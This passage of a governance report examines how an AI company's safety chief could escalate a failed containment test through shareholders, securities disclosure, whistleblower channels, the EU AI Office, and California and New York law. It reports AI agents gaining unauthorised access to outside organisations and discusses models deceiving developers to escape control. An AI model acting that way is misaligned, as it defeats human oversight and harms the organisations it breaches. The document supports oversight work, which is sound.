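Frances Haugen also took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and complained that Facebook had misled its investors. This was an indirect way to raise concerns about harm to users, but investors have legal rights that users lack. Shareholders normally elect the board. They can also inspect some company records, sue directors on the company's behalf, sell their shares, and sue if the company misleads them. These rights are a little like Congress's powers over an agency, but shareholders profit from a successful release. At several AI companies, the shareholders with the most votes also run the company.

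### What shareholders stand to lose

Suppose the safety chief's company is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it went public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The other figures here are invented. Releasing the model on schedule would add $30 billion to the company's value, but the model would have a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm.

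Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts. After a disaster of that size their shares would be worthless, and other people would bear the remaining $8.5 trillion of harm. The expected gains and losses are therefore very different for the two groups:

- Shareholders gain $30 billion and lose at most 0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion, so they come out $15 billion ahead.
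- Society gains the same $30 billion but loses 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion, so it ends up $70 billion worse off.

Shareholders who think only about this investment should favour a release that society should refuse. They would refuse only if the chance of disaster were above 2 per cent ($30 billion divided by $1.5 trillion), whereas society should refuse at anything above 0.3 per cent. If the safety chief's report raised the estimated chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it should change society's decision but not the shareholders'.

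The conflict arises because the potential harm exceeds the company's value. If the worst outcome were $1 trillion of harm and courts made the company pay for all of it, shareholders would bear the whole cost and have good reason to listen to the watchdog.

### Votes on AI

Shareholders usually vote once a year, on directors and shareholder proposals. Most proposals are advisory, but directors who ignore a large majority may lose support when they next stand for election.

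At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat any proposal by themselves. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 53 per cent of Alphabet's votes and Mark Zuckerberg about 61 per cent of Meta's, because their shares carry ten votes each. At each company's 2026 meeting, all ten shareholder proposals failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every ten-vote share followed the board's recommendation and subtracting those votes. *Meta AGM Results* (corpgov) makes a similar adjustment for Zuckerberg's shares.

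| Company and proposal | Support | Estimated support without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
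| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Founder control explains why the proposals for equal voting failed, but none of the AI proposals would have passed even without the founders' votes. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent of the vote in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

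That may be right, and it leaves some hope for a proposal about a specific safety failure. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have not had one to vote on. Their AI proposals in 2026 dealt mainly with data, misinformation and water, and none addressed what the company does when a model fails a containment test.

The best sign of influence is that Alphabet created a board risk and compliance committee in October 2025. It then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. The committee met once in 2025. It isn't clear that shareholders prompted its creation, since Alphabet set it up about eight months before the vote.

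Getting a proposal onto the ballot can also be hard. In 2025 Amazon asked the SEC's staff to agree that it could leave out 12 proposals, and they agreed on five. The staff stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude that year reached a vote.

Public shareholders have even less say at Anthropic, because of the founders' share and the benefit trust. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

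Large investors can apply pressure without a vote. But in November 2023, OpenAI's investors used their pressure to support the chief executive, the person the safety chief would be trying to overrule.

### Records and lawsuits

A shareholder who suspects that directors ignored a warning needs evidence before suing them. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholders who sued over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream used Section 220 to get board minutes, which recorded no discussion of the listeria problem.

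Delaware's courts gradually let shareholders see more than meeting minutes. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes rulings that gave them emails and texts, some many years old. Such a ruling might have given shareholders an email in which the chief executive dismissed a failed safety test.

Companies complained that shareholders' demands for records had become too frequent and burdensome, and in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to make them. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that the law now defines which records shareholders may see and limits some categories to the previous three years. Shareholders can still get board minutes, the papers that directors received for their decisions, and the formal documents that Mayer Brown (2025) lists, such as the company's charter and its general communications to shareholders. They normally can't get informal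 messages, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 21*, and they must describe their purpose with "reasonable particularity" and show how each record relates to it.

Shareholders can probably obtain the safety chief's report if it was among the papers for a board decision, but probably not if the chief executive kept it from the directors.

Shareholders have some ways around this. *Dexit Strategy* (Mondaq) points to an exception for a "clear and compelling" need, which courts could read broadly enough to let shareholders obtain emails and texts again. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) concludes that later cases have kept the right useful. Minutes can also be damaging because of what they leave out, as Blue Bell's were.

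With enough evidence, a shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf, but she must usually first ask the board to sue or show why asking would be pointless. Even if she won, the damages would compensate the company for its own losses, but not the public for the other $8.5 trillion.

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. Anthropic's public purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). To sue, shareholders must own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, for a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*.

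The listing therefore cut the stake that Anthropic's shareholders needed to bring a case from 2 per cent of the company, or $30 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion, to $2 million. That is about 24,100 shares at $83 each, so a small pension fund could bring a case. Shareholders in OpenAI, which had not listed, needed the full 2 per cent, or about $10 billion at the value the company gave itself when it restructured.

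Winning such a case is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. Owning shares in the company isn't by itself a conflict. The experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Directors who read the safety chief's report and approved the release anyway would have a strong defence. Members of the public, who would bear most of the harm, can't bring this claim unless they own enough shares.

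### The investor who owns everything

The calculation about the risky release assumed that the shareholders owned nothing else, but many large investors own a small part of almost every listed company. Index funds, for example, buy shares in every company in a stock market index, so they can't protect themselves from a widespread disaster by choosing better companies. Some governance scholars argue that these investors, known as universal owners, have a financial reason to stop one company from harming the rest.

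An investor who owned the whole market would get the same $30 billion from the release. If all $10 trillion of harm fell on her holdings, her expected loss would be $100 billion and she should refuse, as society should. In practice, share prices would reflect only part of the harm, because they take little account of deaths or of damage to people with no connection to listed companies. But she should still refuse if they reflected more than $3 trillion of it, because a 1 per cent chance of losing $3 trillion cancels out the gain.

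The argument is strongest when AI companies compete for the same customers. Suppose $20 billion of the $30 billion gain would come from customers who leave rival companies. The universal owner has shares in the rivals too, so her real gain is only $10 billion.

| Investor | Gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns only this company | $30 billion | $15 billion | +$15 billion |
| Owns the market, which suffers all the harm | $30 billion | $100 billion | −$70 billion |
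| Owns the market, which suffers $2 trillion of the harm | $30 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| As above, but $20 billion of the gain comes from rivals | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$10 billion |

This investor should care little about the chief executive's fear of falling behind competitors. She could in theory press every developer to slow down at once, which no single company's board can do.

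The law gives little help to a shareholder who wants directors to consider harm outside the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio argued that the directors should consider the harm Meta did to his other investments. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. His argument might be stronger at a public benefit corporation, whose directors have wider duties.

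Index fund managers also have weaker incentives than their investors. If a fund owned 5 per cent of the market, stopping the release in the second row of the table would save its investors $3.5 billion in expectation. At an annual fee of 0.05 per cent, the manager would earn an extra $1.75 million a year. Rival funds would benefit just as much without doing any work. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst made this argument in 2019 and found that the three largest index fund managers spent very little on overseeing companies and tended to defer to the companies' executives.

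Fund managers do sometimes act. In 2021 the big three, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, helped a tiny hedge fund, Engine No. 1, win three seats on Exxon's board after the fund criticized the company's approach to climate change. But Engine No. 1 also argued that Exxon was a poor investment, so the vote doesn't show that the managers would sacrifice one company's profits to protect the others in their portfolios.

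They have since become more cautious. BlackRock supported 47 per cent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4 per cent three years later. It said many of the later proposals were badly designed or unnecessary, which may be partly true, but politics probably mattered too. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued all three managers, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce production. A campaign to slow several AI developers at once could invite a similar suit.

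The Alphabet votes followed a similar pattern. BlackRock held about 355 million votes, and only about 145 million outside votes opposed equal voting rights, so if BlackRock cast all its votes, most must have been in favour. The proposal on AI oversight received 461 million votes in favour, fewer than two managers of BlackRock's size would have held together. The big index funds evidently supported stronger shareholder rights, but they can't all have voted for the AI proposal.

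### What a listed company must tell investors

A shareholder who can't change a company can sell its shares. If enough shareholders do this, the price falls and executives who own shares become poorer. But investors may want the shares despite the risks. Before Anthropic's listing, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-backed pension funds, urged investors to be cautious and asked the bank Goldman Sachs to postpone the sale. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported concerns from other investors and researchers. Anthropic still sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected.

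Investors also have to know about a problem before they can react to it. If the safety chief tipped off one large shareholder, anyone who traded on her secret report could be guilty of insider trading. A listed company has to inform investors as a group, through regular public reports that describe its material risks. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that might not happen, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company.

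This test can miss a danger that falls mostly on other people. A 1 per cent chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of 1 per cent of its value, which the chief executive could argue is too small to matter to investors. The $8.5 trillion of harm to everyone else counts only if it affects the company too, for example by leading to new regulation.

Selling shares to the public led Anthropic to warn investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that an amended version contained new text on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the original filing played down the danger and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Investors can't learn from a general warning that a particular model failed its containment test last week. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s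 IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors could more usefully check whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

A general warning can mislead investors if the problem it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet said in its next quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. After a newspaper revealed the flaw, investors sued. An appeals court let their main claims go ahead in 2021, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million.

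An AI company could face a similar suit if it warned investors that its models might escape when it knew one already had. That risk gives its lawyers a reason to read the safety chief's report. But the Google+ case depended on a leak and took about six years. Saying nothing is also safer than telling half the truth, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence.

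The safety chief could report more directly through the SEC's whistleblower programme, without asking the chief executive. She could stay anonymous if she used a lawyer. If her information led to penalties of more than $1 million, she could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Companies may not obstruct such reports, and in 2024 whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's employment agreements obstructed them.

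However, she would have to allege a breach of securities law, such as a misleading statement to investors about containment. The SEC could investigate and seek penalties for that statement, but it has no power to block a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. Its staff are experts in finance, not AI, and would be unlikely to settle a dispute about the test within three weeks.

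The rules are stricter for an internal auditor. To qualify for a reward, she must generally wait 120 days after reporting a problem internally before going to the SEC. By then, the model would have been on the market for more than three months. She can go sooner if she reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, but the exception doesn't mention harm to anyone else.

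## Regulators with legal powers over developers

The SEC can't keep a dangerous model off the market, but some regulators can stop the activity they oversee. They own no shares in the company, don't need its approval to keep their jobs, and don't lose their authority if its employees threaten to resign. A few also have a designated contact inside each company they regulate, so their record is a useful guide to what an AI regulator could do for the safety chief.

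### The data protection officer

European data protection law requires many companies to have something close to an inspector general. Under Article 37 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must companies whose core business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. Under Article 38, the officer reports directly to the highest level of management, which may not tell her how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. Under Article 39, she monitors whether the company follows the law, cooperates with the national data protection authority and acts as the authority's point of contact.

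A data protection authority can order a company to stop using people's data, and for the most serious breaches it can fine the company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But a company's data protection officer has a weaker reporting channel to the authority than an inspector general has to Congress. She may consult the authority on any matter, but the GDPR doesn't oblige her to report a violation, and she has duties of confidentiality to her employer. When personal data leaks, the company is responsible for notifying the authority.

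The company must also consult the authority before starting a project if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The authority then has eight weeks to respond, or up to 14 in complicated cases. A company that believes it has dealt with the risk doesn't have to consult it, and the safety chief's chief executive would say that his monitoring had done so.

The officer's job protection also does not stop her employer from removing her for reasons unrelated to her work, such as a reorganisation, unless national law is stricter, as it is in Germany.

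In 2023, 25 data protection authorities questioned organisations and their data protection officers about the officers' role and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and that nobody told them how to do their work. But the authorities also found officers with too little time or money, with other duties that conflicted with the role, or without regular access to top management. Many respondents were describing their own jobs to a regulator that could fine their employer, so the positive answers may be too favourable. Replies were less favourable in a survey by the campaign group noyb, also in January 2024, in which about 74 per cent of the data protection professionals who replied thought an authority inspecting an average company would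 find significant violations.

The authorities can act quickly. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. Within 11 days Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. That would be fast enough to delay the safety chief's model, but her failed test, unlike the ChatGPT fault, is not public.

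### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to certify parts on its behalf while they stay on the manufacturer's payroll. Until 2009 the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Boeing then gained the authority to choose and manage these engineers itself.

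Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while developing the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that four of the authorised employees knew about a 2012 simulator result and did not tell the FAA, though the rules may not have required them to. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. The employees' silence may have mattered a great deal, because the same software contributed to both of the crashes that led to the lawsuit against Boeing's directors.

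These engineers formally worked for the regulator, but Boeing decided their pay and career prospects. Congress responded in 2020 by making it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with them and giving the FAA a say in their appointment. Boeing moved them into a separate chain of command, but an expert panel reported in 2024 that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

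An AI regulator short of engineers will also be tempted to rely on the developer's. The safety chief could be an excellent source for the regulator, but she shouldn't also certify the model on its behalf.

### The open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision avoids Boeing's problem because the examiners work for the regulator, and they can see almost any document in the bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full.

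Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve knew that it had serious problems before it failed. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks, including weaknesses in how it managed the risk of running out of cash. In August 2022 the supervisors downgraded their rating of its management and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to specific repairs. They still hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

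Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published his review of the failure that April. He concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Staff told his reviewers that policy under his predecessor had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Barr had an interest in blaming his predecessor, but GAO also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

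In the earlier calculation, the chance that the supervisors received the warnings would be close to 1, and they understood many of them. The step most likely to fail was acting on them. The supervisors had the power to act, but a bank that is still profitable can always ask for another quarter to fix its problems, and each extra quarter seems reasonable at the time. The AI company's chief executive could make the same appeal to a regulator by promising to repair the containment system after the release.

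### The AI Office in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that are designed to escalate. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

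The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and can make any promises the company offers legally binding. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step.

Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A safety officer may also report to the office herself, though the AI Act does not oblige her to. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that people working with a developer can report possible violations confidentially through the office's Whistleblower Tool.

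A safety chief's protection against retaliation depends partly on where she works. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the clause that extends the EU's whistleblower directive to the AI Act. But AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, advises that the directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. A safety chief employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on confidentiality, and she might be easy to identify because very few people could have written her report. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks, but that is a weaker safeguard than a right she could enforce in court.

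The office's first big case concerns containment. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide in late August.

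OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

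The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the office therefore can't act on the incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the office has no authority over a dangerous model until the company is about to sell it or already has.

### What California's law requires of the company

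California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

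The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the Hugging Face hack arguably didn't qualify.

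At a hearing in August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services agreed, saying the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation of the hack.

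A company's quarterly summaries must cover any assessment it makes, so a company that makes fewer or shallower assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward companies for not looking for problems, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments.

### What California lets the watchdog do

SB 53 does more to protect the safety chief personally. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes her job. She may take her evidence to the state attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single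 incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and its listed causes include a model evading its developer's control.

If the company punishes its safety chief, she has to show only that her disclosure contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for a court order while the case continues. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the court to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and to consider the "chilling effect" on her colleagues. On this point, a safety chief in California has a stronger legal position than the dismissed inspectors general, whom Judge Reyes refused to reinstate because they hadn't shown irreparable harm.

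Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share what it receives with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives a company's safety staff a legal route to its directors, although a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the release.

The protection doesn't cover outside evaluators or employees in other roles, though a general California law may protect some of them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the protected group. SB 53 also permits the safety chief to report but doesn't require it, so if she goes to the attorney general, it will look like she chose to turn on her employer.

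### New York, and the chance of a federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so it may miss the same failures, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

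It also creates an oversight office with broad rulemaking power inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office could prove more useful than the shorter deadline, because it may be able to demand more detail without new legislation.

The text Hochul first signed protected employees who took serious concerns to the attorney general, according to the National Law Review. The March amendments rewrote much of that text, so a safety chief in New York would be safer relying on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects an employee who tells a public body about something she reasonably believes is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. She usually has to try to raise the problem with her employer first.

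| Regulator | What the company must report | What the safety chief may report herself | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, and whatever the office requests | Possible breaches of the AI Act | Withdrawal of the model from the EU, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
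| New York's Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Danger or illegality, under the general whistleblower law | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Congress could override the state laws, including SB 53, and courts could strike them down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, although some bills circulating that autumn would have overridden state rules.

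### Three weeks in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose the safety chief works in San Francisco for a company that sells its models in Europe. She submits her report through the Whistleblower Tool 15 working days before the release.

According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office should acknowledge her report within seven working days and tell her within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. She may therefore not learn that it is competent until the day before the release. She can expect to hear within three months, or about ten weeks after the release, what the office has done, though in exceptional cases this may take six months. The office could move much faster if someone recognised how urgent the report was, but it would then face the argument that her failed test is exempt research.

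The argument weakens considerably on the day of release, because the company must by then have assessed and reduced the model's risks. Companies that signed the code of practice must also send the office a report on the model at about that time. The office's engineers could compare that report with the safety chief's account to see whether the company had left out the failed test. The office could demand the logs and, if the answers were bad enough, require the company to withdraw the model from Europe. This would come too late to prevent an escape on the first day, but Congress would probably be slower.

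The office's power to withdraw a model from the market matters more than its power to fine. If the company has an annual turnover of $60 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, the largest possible fine is $1.8 billion, far less than the $30 billion that the release was worth to shareholders in the earlier example. A company excluded from the whole European market would lose $1 billion in revenue a month, so its lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine within two months. The office would probably exclude only the new model, but the chief executive can't be sure how long that would last or whether other governments would follow.

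The company probably has no incident to report in Sacramento. Nobody has been hurt, and a containment test is meant to find out whether the model will try to escape, so the failure falls outside the definition of an incident. It might belong in the next quarterly summary. If the summary schedule is unrelated to the company's release dates, the chance that a summary falls due within any given three weeks is about 23 per cent (3 of the quarter's 13 weeks).

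The safety chief can write to the attorney general herself that afternoon. If the company's framework requires it to resolve failed containment tests before a release, she can also point to a specific breach. His office could call the company's lawyers the next day, which might make a cautious chief executive reconsider. But SB 53 gives him no power to halt a release. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, identifies the lack of an emergency power as one of the law's main gaps. The attorney general could ask a court for an order under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but nobody knows whether that would work. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for one violation is $1 million, or one thirty-thousandth of what the release is worth to shareholders.

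The attorney general can pass the watchdog's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. SB 53 has no matching provision for the company's quarterly summaries, which only officials with a specific need may see. The watchdog's account could therefore reach elected politicians more easily than the company's.

California may soon be able to do more. In November 2026 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, set out recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent safety testing during a model's training and development and after its release. With both powers, California could be better placed than the EU to act before a model is released. The legislature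 would still have to pass these recommendations.

### A duty to report

All three regimes, like the GDPR, let the watchdog decide whether to report. An inspector general who finds a flagrant problem must report it, and that duty protects her because her agency can hardly call her disloyal for obeying the law.

US securities law has a corporate version of the seven-day letter. If an outside auditor finds a serious illegal act and management won't correct it, she may have to report this formally to the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the auditor doesn't receive proof that it has, she must send her report to the SEC herself, even if she resigns. An equivalent rule for AI would require the safety chief to notify a regulator whenever management overruled her on a failed containment test, and to attach the chief executive's reasons.

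The auditors' rule also shows how such a duty can fail. The SEC received only about 30 of these reports between 1996 and mid-2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors could avoid the duty by not reaching the conclusion that triggered it. A safety chief might similarly describe a failed test as inconclusive, or her colleagues might stop showing her results she would have to pass on. A trigger that leaves little room for judgement would help. It is usually a matter of fact whether the model left its test environment, but lawyers could argue for months about whether it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the wording used in SB 53.

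### Capture, investment and blame

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulatory capture, as economists call this, can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with them that they come to share their views.

AI regulation has few experts, so moves between government and AI companies are hard to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement SB 53, had 13 authors. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is the former benefit trustee who now works for Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the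 companies. But an official who expects to apply for a job at a developer in two years may be reluctant to block its biggest release.

Evidence from banking suggests that concern for the local economy can do more to make regulators lenient than the prospect of a job in the industry. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed by law, so researchers can compare how strict they are. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They found no support for the claim that state officials were lenient because they wanted industry jobs. State officials seemed to give more weight to local economic conditions than federal officials did, and differences in resources explained some of the gap.

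California has an unusually large stake in its AI companies, so this finding should worry the safety chief. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had urged caution, calling the dangers hypothetical. After the hacks of summer 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The companies were no less valuable to the state, but the danger had become public and he could expect some of the blame for the next incident.

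OpenAI changed its position too. It had opposed SB 1047, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may have learned from the incident, and it may also have noticed that large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller competitors can, which is the sort of motive Stigler had in mind.

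The EU has fewer AI jobs to lose, but it depends heavily on American software and wants access to the newest models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined an invitation in the spring of 2026 to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. The Commission replied that it would obtain access to the model, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) notes that large European fines on US technology companies have irritated President Trump. Officials deciding whether to order the withdrawal of an American model would know that it could quickly lead to a trade dispute.

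Public blame pushes regulators the other way, but it fades. In October 2025, less than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent. A legal duty can last longer. If the law required the AI Office to explain in writing within a week why it had or had not acted on a report of a containment failure, its staff would have to consider how that explanation would look after an escape.

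### Who would read the report

When the European Commission gained its new powers, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Commission announced that it would add 38 staff to the AI Office. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few outside specialists are qualified to evaluate the most advanced ones. The office can call on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts. That is a respectable start for routine supervision, but the same people must also deal with replies from more than 30 companies and two possible investigations.

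California's Office of Emergency Services has expertise in disaster response, and its California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal for SB 53 reports. Settling a dispute about whether a containment test was realistic requires a different kind of specialist. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will often have the resources or expertise for the most serious cases, and recommend sharing information with the federal government and using outside auditors.

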